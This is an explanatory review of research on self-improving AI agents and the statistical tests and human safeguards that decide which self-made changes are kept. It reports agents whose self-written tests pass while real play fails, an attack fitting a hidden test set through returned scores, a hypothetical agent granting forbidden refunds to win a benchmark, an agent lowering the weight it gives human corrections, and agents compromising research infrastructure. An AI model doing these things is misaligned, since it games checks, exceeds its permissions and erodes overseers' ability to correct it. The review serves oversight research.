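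The experiments by He also suggest that the effect of self-revision depends on whether there is a clear fault to repair. A small model's score rose by 5.4 points on average when it revised instructions that contained planted errors, but fell by 19 points when it revised instructions without them. Those latter revisions tended to fix the question the model had seen, but they also broke 31% of the answers that had been right, often by rewriting a line that controlled the answers' length and format. In a second study, where the model couldn't change that line, the losses were about a point or less.

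Any change to an agent can break things as well as repair them, and strong agents have more to lose. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, express this as

gain = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *q*

where *p* is the original success rate, *r* is the share of failures that the change repairs and *q* is the share of successes that it breaks. Suppose a change repairs 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes:

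| Original success rate | Gained | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 points | 2 points | +22 |
| 50% | 15 points | 5 points | +10 |
| 75% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 90% | 3 points | 9 points | −6 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score from 20% to 50%. Even a crude change can help a lot when an agent starts that low, so the gain is weak evidence of how much the same method would help an agent that already solves 90% of its tasks.

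Xia and colleagues found a case where the losses were larger. They used an existing method, Meta-Harness, to improve an agent on one set of coding tasks, and its score on that set rose. On a different benchmark, DeepSWE, its success rate fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The agent gained 12.7 points on tasks it had previously failed but lost 16.8 on tasks it had previously solved. Xia and colleagues' own method, which adds advice only in situations where it seems relevant, raised the DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 76.4%. It gained about as much as Meta-Harness on previously failed tasks but lost only 9.7 points on previously solved ones. So gains from harness changes can carry over to a new benchmark even for a fairly strong agent, though 3.2 points is only three or four of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

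In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in 16 evolved agents. They combined four improvement methods with two harnesses and two benchmarks, one for banking tasks and one for command-line tasks, and ran every task eight times. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved, but failed all eight attempts at some tasks that the original had solved at least once. One agent gained 13 banking tasks and lost 10, while its average success rate rose by 5.2 points.

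Some of this turnover must be chance. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If two identical agents each made eight attempts, there would be a 49% chance that only one of them solved it. But a company that upgrades its agent still has reason to check the tasks the old version handled well, because the average score can rise even if the new version is worse at work that matters to the company.

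Some of the improvement was real, too. On test tasks that the loop had not used, the average success rate rose for 10 of the 16 agents. The published figures for each group of tasks imply an average gain across all 16 agents of about 2.8 points on the tasks used for feedback and 1.6 on the test tasks, so more than half of this small gain carried over. Most of the agents that improved also cost more to run.

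Companies face two further problems when they use such a loop on their own work. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that the loop needs a way to check results, which ordinary work rarely provides. The loop can use practice tasks instead, but the company has to know that they resemble the work. *DarwinX* also leaves open how much of an evolved harness stays useful when the company switches to a new model. If little of it stays useful, the company has to repeat the search for each new model.

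### Does reusing a benchmark do as much harm as theory allows?

Reusing a test often does less harm in practice than it could in theory. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found less overfitting (fitting a system too closely to particular test data) than the theory permits on ImageNet and on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. This fits the finding by Recht and colleagues that ImageNet programs kept largely the same ranking when tested on new photographs.

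Competing systems resemble each other, so choosing the best one inflates its score less. The test sets were also large. ImageNet programs are usually compared on 50,000 photographs. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and choosing the best of 1,000 equally good programs would inflate the score by only about 0.6 points. On a 100-task agent benchmark, choosing the best of eight can inflate it by 7 points.

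Self-improving agents can also get more detailed feedback than Kaggle competitors, who mainly see a score for each entry. The Darwin Gödel Machine's o1 model read full records of failed tasks, including the hidden-test results. This detail makes it easier to find a real fault, but also to write a change that helps only on those tasks. So although the ImageNet and Kaggle studies are a good reason not to dismiss every reused benchmark, they don't show that a small agent benchmark is safe to reuse.

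Agent studies provide some reassurance that gains extend beyond the tasks used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on the full Polyglot set were more than two-thirds as large as its gains on the 50 search tasks. Its successor, Hyperagents, gained 18 points on the full set, compared with 20 on the search tasks.

An evaluator can avoid much of the uncertainty by keeping some tasks out of the improvement loop. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that call their systems recursive self-improvement, meaning that each improvement helps to produce the next. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in choosing it, and 22% repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results on separate tasks. An AI model did most of the first classification and made many mistakes. People checked a random sample and found lower figures, 45% and 14%. A study without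 these tests may still have found a real improvement, but readers can't tell how much of its reported gain to believe.

### Is the new agent better at improving agents?

An agent could become much better at repairing code without becoming better at deciding how to change its own harness. Rising scores can't show whether this has happened, because the agent doing the improving and the agent being improved change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. A is hard to improve, and any method will add only 0.1 to its score. B has one simple fault, and any method will add 0.8. If an early version of the improver works on A and a later version works on B, the later version looks eight times as good, even though the two versions are equally good at improving agents.

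To compare the two improvers fairly, researchers have to give each one a copy of the same starting agent and the same budget, then test the resulting agents. Chen and colleagues call this a swap test.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piekos and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same distinction to guide its search. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores of their own. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Suppose one agent scores 45% and its children average 44%, while another scores 40% and its children average 48%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour the first agent as a parent, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true quality of an agent's descendants would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's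 original Gödel Machine. A real system has to estimate that quality from the few descendants it has tested.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's own score is a poor guide to its potential. *Beneath the Surface* took four groups of four evolved agents and produced three new versions of each agent by the same method. The highest-scoring agent did not improve most on average in any group. That agent may have had less room to improve, and three versions per agent is a small sample. The usual rules for choosing a parent agent picked the best one more often than chance on the command-line tasks, but less often than chance on the banking tasks.

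The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs also provide little evidence that better agents make better changes. In the main SWE-bench run, He found that a typical change repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Changes by higher-scoring agents didn't raise the score more than changes by lower-scoring ones. The changes also didn't seem to target the failures that prompted them. Across 145 changes in six runs, the new agent had an 8.3% success rate on the failed task that o1 had read about, and 11.6% on the parent's other failed tasks. Seeing a particular failure therefore gave no detectable advantage in repairing it, but the changes could still have been useful, because o1 was asked for general improvements.

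He then simulated the run with changes that varied in quality but had an average effect of zero. The median best score was 51%, close to the 50% that the real system reached. In the simulation, some changes really helped, and the system made progress by building on those and neglecting the rest. The final agent could therefore be much better than the first even if no agent had become better at choosing changes. The simulation used figures from the same logs, so it shows that this explanation is possible but doesn't rule out others.

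The simulated best scores mostly fell between 37% and 65%. The logs contain only one run for each version of the system on SWE-bench, so the gap between 50% and 39% could easily be chance. However, agents that edited themselves had one clear advantage, in that 49% of their attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the original agent made all the changes. The original agent also became less successful as the run went on, perhaps because the code it had to edit looked less and less like its own. More working agents give the system more to choose from, even if the average change is no better.

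In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to let agents improve the improvement process itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents couldn't change the human-written procedure that turned a failure into a proposal. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. Because the meta agent can rewrite itself, it can change how it looks for improvements. Some hyperagents added a record of past scores and a memory of which changes had worked. The rules for choosing parents and testing agents stayed fixed.

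The researchers ran the system five times, each time on paper review and robotics together, and scored it on separate test tasks. In paper review, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The median test score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an existing AI reviewer. In robotics, the agent wrote the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking and was tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The test score rose from 0.06 to 0.37.

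The starting score of 0 in paper review exaggerates the gain. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, and coin-toss guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 0.59 in paper review and 0.35 in robotics, and the differences from Hyperagents were not statistically significant. Hyperagents did about as well without this manual work, which is useful.

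To test whether the meta agents had improved, Zhang and colleagues moved them to a new kind of work, grading solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Each meta agent stayed fixed while it produced up to 50 new task agents. An earlier version of the experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent, so Chen and colleagues didn't count it as a swap test. The version of November 2026 also moves each part separately:

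| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Median gain in test score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

When both started with the same task agent and had the same number of attempts, the experienced meta agent did far better than the original one. This is some of the most direct evidence that a system has become better at improving agents. But the starting task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so the test mainly shows that the experienced meta agent could get a broken agent working.

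Other studies rarely make a comparison like this. In an audit by Chen and colleagues, 26 studies claimed a better improvement process. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and a matched budget. Three of the four found that the later improver was better, and the fourth had mixed results. One of the four tested a system called MetaRSI, whose original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and whose updated improver raised it by 7.2. Improvement processes can therefore get better, but there is much less evidence that they keep getting better round after round. Zhang and colleagues also state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

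Much of the experienced system's advantage disappeared over time. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves on the grading task, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. The gain was also much smaller when the system started with a grader that already worked. Over 200 rounds, an experienced meta agent raised the accuracy of a human-designed grader on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

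## Which tests could decide whether a self-made change is kept?

A loop that keeps every change with a higher score will collect useless and harmful changes along with the good ones. A stricter rule can keep out most of the bad changes, but it will also reject some real improvements and usually needs more test data.

### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine has the strictest rule, because it changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof must compare making the change with leaving the machine as it is and continuing to search for proofs.

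Such a proof can be about probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule it out. But it needs an exact mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings. For a coding agent adding a new editing tool, the description would have to cover what users will ask for and how a language model with billions of parameters will respond. Nobody has such a description, so practical systems rely on tests, even though chance will sometimes make the results misleading.

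### Why limited feedback protects a test set

A sample of tasks becomes less trustworthy as a loop reuses it, because each new change depends on how earlier changes scored. Using new tasks for every decision would solve this, but good agent tasks are expensive to make. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", and Blum and Hardt proposed the "Ladder". Both let people use the same hidden test data many times by limiting what they learn from it.

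*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier methods for reusing test data, the reusable holdout and the Ladder. The reusable holdout draws on techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an answer reveals little about any one example. The Ladder is a leaderboard method that releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the best so far. If the best score is 70% and an entry gets 70.2%, its makers learn only that they haven't clearly beaten 70%.

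Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested an attack that fits a system to a hidden test set using only the returned scores. With exact scores, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. The system's apparent improvement exceeded its real improvement by 3.24 on their error scale, about twice the limit in their theory (1.64). Rounding the scores, using the Ladder, or scoring each attempt on a fresh subset kept the gap below that limit.

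### How REUSE makes a decision

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, returns even less information than a rounded score. It aims for at least a 95% probability that every change it keeps during a whole run is a real improvement.

In each round, the agent uses separate practice data to produce up to *K* changed versions of the current system. REUSE runs each version and the current system on the same hidden tasks. It ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, since these don't show which is better. Suppose that *M* tasks remain and that the new version wins *n*₊ of them. REUSE then applies a sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would do at least as well:

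*P*(at least *n*₊ heads in *M* tosses)

A new version that is no better than the old one would win at least 59 out of 100 comparisons 4.4% of the time. An ordinary test at the 5% level would therefore accept a new version that wins 59, but REUSE requires stronger evidence. If several versions pass, REUSE keeps the one with the largest gain.

The agent then learns only which version REUSE kept, if any. With eight versions, there are nine possible answers, so the first round can lead to at most nine different sets of proposals in the second. If the agent saw each version's score on 2,000 tasks instead, each score could take 2,001 values. Because there are so few answers, REUSE can count every path the run might have taken and allow for a mistake on each one.

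In round *t*, after *p* promotions, REUSE allows each comparison this chance of error:

*α* · *w*<sub>t</sub> · *v*<sub>p</sub> / (C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*<sup>*p*+1</sup>)

where *w*<sub>t</sub> = 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) and *v*<sub>p</sub> = 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)). The total error allowed for the run is *α*. C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which *p* of the earlier rounds had promotions. One factor of *K* for each promotion covers which version won, and one more covers the comparisons in the current round. The weights *w*<sub>t</sub> and *v*<sub>p</sub> share out the total so that it never exceeds *α*, however long the run lasts.

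With *α* = 0.05 and *K* = 8, the allowance in round 1 is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. In round 10, after two promotions, C(9, 2) is 36 and 8³ is 512, so the allowance is 0.05 × 1/110 × 1/12 ÷ (36 × 512), or about 2 in a billion. REUSE spends half of each allowance on the sign test and half on a cautious estimate of how large the improvement is. The evidence it needs rises accordingly:

| Test | Allowance | Wins needed out of 100 tasks with different results |
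|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test | 0.05 | 59 |
| REUSE, round 1 | 0.0016 | 67 |
| REUSE, round 10 after two promotions | 0.000000002 | 80 |

Sun and colleagues show why the standard has to rise with each promotion, at least for a broad class of similar rules. An agent could combine each small real improvement with a meaningless quirk, and adjust the improvement so that the version passes only if the quirk happens to suit the hidden tasks. Each promoted version is a real improvement, but the agent also learns from its promotion that the quirk suits those tasks. The agent can then propose a change that strengthens all of those quirks and improves nothing, and this change will pass if the standard rises too slowly.

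The high standard is a serious problem for small agent benchmarks. In round 10 of the example, a version tested on a 100-task benchmark would have to gain at least 30 tasks to pass, and more if it lost any. An agent can save some of the allowance by screening its proposals on practice data, because only rounds that use the hidden tasks count towards *t*. If it submits one version at a time and has had two promotions, its fourth submission could pass by gaining 15 tasks and losing none, which is still a very large improvement for one change.

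### The REUSE experiment

The experiment used far more than 100 test cases. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tried to improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land from data such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds it proposed up to eight versions, each changing at most two settings. Sun and colleagues ran the loop 30 times with 2,000 hidden examples, then used another 50,000 examples to check whether each promotion had really helped:

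| Rule for keeping a version | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the eight, if it beats the current system | 390 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| A separate 5% test for each version | 193 | 4 | 6.45 |
| A 5% error budget split equally over 1,600 comparisons | 38 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE made no false promotions and reached almost the same final gain as the simplest rule, with a quarter as many changes. So the simplest rule's 75 false promotions did little lasting harm here, probably because the loop later found enough real improvements. But they made its score less accurate. Its final score on the hidden examples overstated its real gain by 0.43 points. The overstatement for REUSE was 0.05 points, which is within the range of chance.

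Much of REUSE's success came from screening. The proposer had 20,000 practice examples, and REUSE tested a version on the hidden examples only if it had clearly done well on the practice ones. In a follow-up test of ten runs, REUSE used the hidden examples about four times per run. The rule that split its budget equally tested every version on them in every round. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE use the hidden examples in every round too, it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs, fewer than the equal split. The error formula therefore doesn't make REUSE more efficient than a simpler rule, but it does provide a guarantee that still holds when the loop reuses the same examples.

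The task in the experiment was also much easier than improving an agent. The program sorted rows of a table into two classes, and the small proposer chose from a short list of settings. An agent loop may have 100 tasks, expensive runs and far more possible changes. Nobody has shown that REUSE finds enough improvements under those conditions.

The guarantee covers only tasks from the same source as the hidden ones, so a company couldn't use it to judge whether a change that helps with bug fixes also helps with customer complaints. It also doesn't hold if the hidden tasks influenced the system beforehand, as they would have if the underlying model was trained on the benchmark.

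### Rules that promise less or need more data

A company that can't meet REUSE's standard of evidence could accept a weaker guarantee. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the comparison between the old and new versions as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The stake grows by half when only the new version solves a task and halves when only the old version does. PACE keeps the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Testing can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20, which saves test runs.

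ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models while another model proposed changes to their instructions. In one set of runs, where no large improvement was available, a loop that kept every change that raised the score made 13 to 21 changes per run. At least 72% of those changes were useless, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made less than one change per run. But PACE can miss part of a real gain. When an improvement of about 18 points was available, it gained 14 on average.

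PACE limits the error for each version, not for the whole run, so it could keep up to five of 100 useless versions on average. Its proof also doesn't cover loops that use earlier results to design later versions. These limits may not matter much in practice. The separate 5% tests in the forest experiment follow the same idea, and with 10,000 hidden examples they led to a final gain of 7.23 points, compared with 7.19 for REUSE. They made three false promotions in 30 runs. The language model in that experiment wasn't trying to exploit the test, and a loop that was might get more bad changes past PACE.

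Wu and colleagues' method, SGM, limits the chance of even one false promotion in the whole run, as REUSE does. But it needs a new sample for each test, drawn after the agent has finished the change. If the limit for the run is 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of a false promotion, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The samples can come from one large pool, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool.

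Wu and colleagues demonstrated SGM on an image-recognition program. Each test used 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 pictures and compared two versions on the pictures that only one of them classified correctly. The first new version got 3,941 of these right and the old one got 954, and SGM kept the new version. The second new version had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the test it got 401 right against 405, and SGM rejected it. Smaller improvements can be hard to confirm. In one of their simulated cases, a test at the 5% level had a 29% chance of accepting a real gain, but at the stricter level used for the tenth test, the chance was under 5%.

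Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared such rules on language-model agents that answered questions or wrote code. They also introduced TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious damage. These are averages over three benchmarks and two models, with five runs of each combination:

| Rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that didn't help |
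|---|---|---|
| Keep any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM, better of two versions | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% |

SGM kept almost none of the changes it tested. It might have done better with a different statistical test, because the two that Gao and colleagues used are cautious and general-purpose. It also had only 200 validation examples, which is closer to the size of real agent benchmarks than the number in the forest experiment.

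The simple rule of keeping any change that raised the score again produced a good final gain, although nearly half the changes didn't help. The stricter rules made progress steadier. On average, the largest drop in real performance during a run was 5 points for the simple rule and less than 0.1 for TRUST. A company that puts each new version into use would expose its customers to these drops.

TRUST did much better in these runs than its guarantee requires. With the settings used, it guarantees that on average no more than 30% of accepted changes will lower performance by 10 points or more, and smaller drops don't count. The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much reusing the validation data inflates results, and Gao and colleagues don't provide a way to work out that amount from the data.

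### Tests that agents write for themselves

All these rules assume that the agent doesn't control the test. But programming agents often write their own tests, and a loop could use those to decide which changes to keep. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that wrote programs to play Atari video games and also wrote tests of those programs. Each agent could change both over ten rounds.

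GPT-5.5's program for the game *Pong* scored a perfect 1.00 on the model's own tests. In real games it scored −21, the worst possible result and slightly worse than random play. Its *Breakout* program also scored 1.00 on the model's own tests but 7.4 in real games, compared with 30.5 for a human player. An agent can produce this mismatch without intending to cheat, because if it misunderstands how the ball moves, it may build the same mistake into both the program and the test.

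Guo and colleagues then added a hidden check that the agent could neither read nor change. It compared the new program with the current one, rejected the new one if it was clearly worse, and told the agent only the decision. For six models playing *Breakout*, the average score was:

| What decided whether to keep a change | Average score |
|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 |
| The agent's own tests, which it could only make stricter | 7.3 |
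| Hidden check, decision only | 21.5 |
| Hidden check, with its scores shown to the agent | 15.4 |

The hidden check helped all six models, and no model averaged higher when the agent saw its scores than when they were hidden. This supports the idea behind REUSE and the Ladder. But each model had only three runs per condition, and the results varied greatly. One model's best and worst scores with the hidden check were 52 points apart.

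The hidden check accepts a program that scores slightly worse than the current one, because a small drop may be due to chance. If a rule like this allows a 1-point loss each time, ten accepted changes could lower the score by a total of 10 points. Wu and colleagues note that researchers have studied the same problem, known as bio-creep, in rules for approving updates to medical software. A loop can prevent this by comparing each new version's score with the best score so far as well as with the current version's.

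Mittal and Gupta's sealed audit counts such losses. It rewards an agent for reducing its error on a fixed hidden test and penalizes it for any increase. Suppose the error goes from 10 to 8, back to 10 and to 8 again. The rewards are 2, −2 and 2, which add up to the real improvement of 2. If the audit counted only the reductions, the agent would get 4 and could get more by repeatedly getting worse and then better.

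With a limited number of test examples, the total reward can still be too high. Mittal and Gupta prove that the excess is at most twice the largest difference between test error and true error for any system the agent could become. If the agent could become any of 1,000 systems fixed in advance, and error is measured as a percentage, their formula limits the excess to about 10 points with 2,000 test examples (with 95% confidence). With 100 examples, the limit is about 46 points, which is too loose to be useful. If the agent can memorise the test, the limit may be meaningless. In one experiment, a system trained directly on 24 test examples appeared to improve by 2.39 on the error scale but actually got worse by 1.50.

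### Changes that raise a score but harm later learning

A change can also raise an agent's current score while making its later scores less informative. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives an example in which a system learns to separate two kinds of points on a line using a polynomial. The system is allowed to raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results on the data it has.

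A polynomial of degree 1 can separate the points at only one place. A polynomial of degree 9 can correctly label any ten points, even if the labels are random, so a perfect result on ten points gives no assurance about the next one. Each increase in degree looked like an improvement, but the system now needs many more examples before a good result is evidence that it will label new points correctly.

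Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a system can label in every possible way. They call a system learnable if, with enough examples, it will probably get close to the best rule available to it, wherever the examples come from. They prove that a self-modifying system stays learnable if and only if there is a fixed limit on the flexibility of everything its rule for accepting changes could lead it to become. Without a limit, no number of examples is enough for every case. Proving that each change brings an immediate benefit doesn't guarantee that a system stays learnable.

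An agent with a fixed model could run into the same problem through its memory. If it can store unlimited notes, it could write down the answer to every practice task and learn nothing that helps with new ones. Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if the new version does better on separate validation data by a set margin and its flexibility stays below a cap that depends on the amount of training data.

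The theorem is about a worst-case guarantee. An agent that loses this guarantee may still learn well, and large neural networks often do well on new data despite being flexible enough to memorise a great deal. The cap is also difficult to apply directly, because it is hard to calculate the flexibility of an agent that can rewrite its prompts, tools and memory.

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses practical limits instead. Its loop allows fewer edits per round as the run goes on, rejects edits that mention particular test tasks, and requires a larger gain from changes that make the agent more expensive to run. It also runs the unchanged agent several times to measure how much its score varies by chance, and rejects any version that scores below the best so far by more than that amount. An agent improved this way gained 6.0 points on the command-line tasks used in the loop and 1.8 on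 SWE-bench Verified, which the loop had never used. RRSI has no statistical guarantee, but the SWE-bench gain is evidence that the improvement carried over to a different benchmark, which REUSE doesn't guarantee.

### What the tests cannot detect

Even a reliable improvement in a score may come from faster search rather than an ability to solve new tasks. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of repairing small logic programs. One tried possible repairs in order and needed 1,094 checks on average. The other used each failed check to rule out further repairs and needed about 10. With a limit of 35 checks per task, the first method would solve 1.6% of the tasks and the second all of them, although without a limit both could solve the same 2,187 tasks and no others.

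A test also can't correct a benchmark that rewards the wrong thing. Suppose a customer service benchmark counts a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing. An agent changes itself to grant refunds that the company's rules forbid, so more customers are satisfied and stop writing. The new version would win most of the comparisons, and REUSE, PACE and SGM would all keep it if they had enough tasks. Adding more tasks would only strengthen the evidence for keeping it. Wu and colleagues state that no error budget can repair a badly chosen objective.

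Tests can also miss rare harm, since most test sets are too small to include an example of it. If an agent deletes a customer's data during a test, the sign test counts it as one lost task, which a single gained task can offset. A grader that checks only whether the agent answered the customer's question wouldn't count the deletion at all. Sun and colleagues suggest extending REUSE to measures such as safety and cost, so that a change has to pass on those as well. Someone would still have to anticipate the harm and write a test for it, or notice it when deciding whether to approve the change.

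## What can people and institutions check that a test cannot?

If a customer service agent learns to grant forbidden refunds, that change can pass every statistical rule for keeping it, but a manager who read the agent's new instructions would probably see the problem. People can also check what the agent has access to, who controls its score and whether anyone could undo the change. Developers have proposed six main safeguards for self-improving agents: isolation, an evaluator the agent can't edit, a record of every change, a way to restore earlier versions, human approval of consequential changes, and limits on speed and scope. They already use most of these, but there is little evidence of how much harm the safeguards prevent.

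### Isolation

Isolation means running an agent, and any code it writes, in an environment cut off from other systems. Zhang and colleagues did this in the Hyperagents experiments, where agents rewrote the method they used to improve themselves. They ran all agent-written code in containers with a restricted set of files, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computation. If a faulty change deleted files or never stopped running, the damage would be confined to the container.

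Isolation doesn't improve the change itself, and it can slow research. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. Its earlier isolation was evidently too weak. OpenAI restored the service with many more restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Computation used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

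### An evaluator the agent can't edit

An agent that can edit its own grader can give itself any score. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agents couldn't change the scoring and had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that these restrictions prevent test tasks from leaking but don't stop an agent from gaming its practice scores.

Agents also pick up the faults of a fixed evaluator. The paper-review agents learned to predict which papers human reviewers had accepted in the past, so copying those reviewers' biases could improve their scores. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that errors from poor feedback can build up over successive rounds. People outside the loop therefore have to keep revising the evaluator, and Zhang and colleagues recommend new tasks and several measures.

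Keeping parts of the system fixed could hold back its progress. Zhang and colleagues tested this for one part by letting agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The average test score on paper review and robotics was 0.43 with random choice, 0.49 when agents rewrote the rule, and 0.53 with the fixed, human-designed rule. With five runs of each, these differences could be chance, but there was no sign that the fixed rule did any harm. Nobody tried letting the agents edit the scoring. The Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues are better evidence for protecting the evaluator, since a hidden check more than doubled the average score on *Breakout*.

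### A record of changes and a way back

A useful record shows which version each agent came from, what changed and how it then performed. Zhang and colleagues published logs of every prompt, tool call, code change, failure and test result. Such records let people find problems that nobody was looking for at the time. For example, an analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine by He used the published logs to show that a typical change broke almost as many tasks as it repaired.

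One Hyperagents run shows how a record can help locate a fault. Version 64 of a paper-review agent predicted 61% of the decisions correctly and accepted about half of the papers. Version 66 got 52% right and accepted 94%. In its notes, the agent blamed the changes in version 65, which had added phrases such as "critical yet fair", for making it too lenient. A person with the code changes and scores could check that explanation. The official record should be kept where the agent can't alter it, since an agent's account of its own history may be wrong.

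Logs are easy to store but take a long time to read. If a run makes 200 changes and each takes 15 minutes to understand, a full review takes 50 hours.

When someone finds a bad change, developers can roll the agent back to the version before it. Hyperagents keep an archive of old versions anyway, so this is easy if the fault is found early. It is harder if a fault introduced in version 65 isn't found until version 80. Going back to version 64 also removes the 15 later changes, and developers would have to test the useful ones again, because some may depend on the faulty one. Rollback restores only the agent, so it can't recall an email the agent sent or recover customer data it deleted.

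### Can people still correct the changed agent?

An agent that modifies itself may become harder to correct even if it still behaves well. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that tests show how such an agent behaves now, but its safety also depends on whether it can still learn from corrections after further changes, an ability they call "teachability".

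In one of their examples, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and can change how much weight it gives to each. In simplified form:

change in behaviour = *a* × task reward + *b* × correction

Suppose the corrections lower the agent's task score, so the agent reduces *b* from 1 to 0.1. People now need ten times as much correction to get the same effect. The agent could make this change without intending to resist people, and it could still pass all its current tests.

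Wang and colleagues propose testing for this by giving the agent a batch of corrections and measuring how much the agent changes in response. A developer could use the same batch before and after each change the agent makes to itself. The corrections should also affect how the agent handles similar cases, because an agent that only memorises the corrected examples hasn't learned the general point. Wang and colleagues also suggest reserving some of the agent's capacity to learn for future corrections.

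The evidence is thin so far. Wang and colleagues ran a small simulation in which performance stayed nearly the same while corrections lost their effect, and they don't claim to have shown this in deployed systems. Other researchers have found that neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, which makes the concern more plausible. But a developer who keeps an old version outside the agent's control can go back to it instead of correcting the new one. Going back is easy for systems like Hyperagents, which change the code around a fixed model. It would be harder if corrections lost their effect gradually and the developer had come to depend on the new version before anyone noticed.

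### Human approval and the pace of change

A company could accept small changes based on test results alone and require a person to approve consequential ones, such as those that give the agent new permissions or change what counts as success. An approver can catch the forbidden refunds because, unlike a test, a person can object to the goal itself. But approval takes time, and reviewers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Small changes can also add up to a consequential one, as when each of ten changes gives the agent access to one more folder.

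Zhang and colleagues state that people oversaw all their experiments, but don't report how many changes anyone stopped. The experiments therefore show that oversight was possible at that scale, but not how well it worked.

Approval also becomes harder as agents get faster. Suppose an agent makes 50 changes a day and the staff can review 20 properly. If every change waits for approval, 300 will be in the queue after ten days. If the staff review a random 20 each day and let the rest through, a harmful change has a 60% chance of going unreviewed, and the agent may build further changes on top of it.

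Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them, and that safeguards such as isolation may become strained or unworkable. They don't think safety can rest only on absolute guarantees or on fully understanding a system, so people will have to decide how much to trust it in return for its benefits. Progress in their own agents levelled off within a few hundred rounds, so these agents are not yet evidence of runaway change.

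Limits on speed and scope can keep changes few enough for people to review. A developer can limit the number of rounds, the amount of computation or the parts of the system that an agent may edit, though this slows improvement. But a limit on one system may move activity to another. On 7 August, OpenAI required more secure environments for its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing capacity allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, but the capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

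The restriction reduced work on the model it covered, as intended. But a rule meant to slow a company's overall research would also have to cover other uses of the computing capacity it frees.

### People and agents doing research together

People could also take part in the research instead of only approving its results. Weston and Foerster (2025) proposed this as "co-improvement", in which people and AI systems work together to improve AI. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested what human direction adds when an agent builds a new benchmark.

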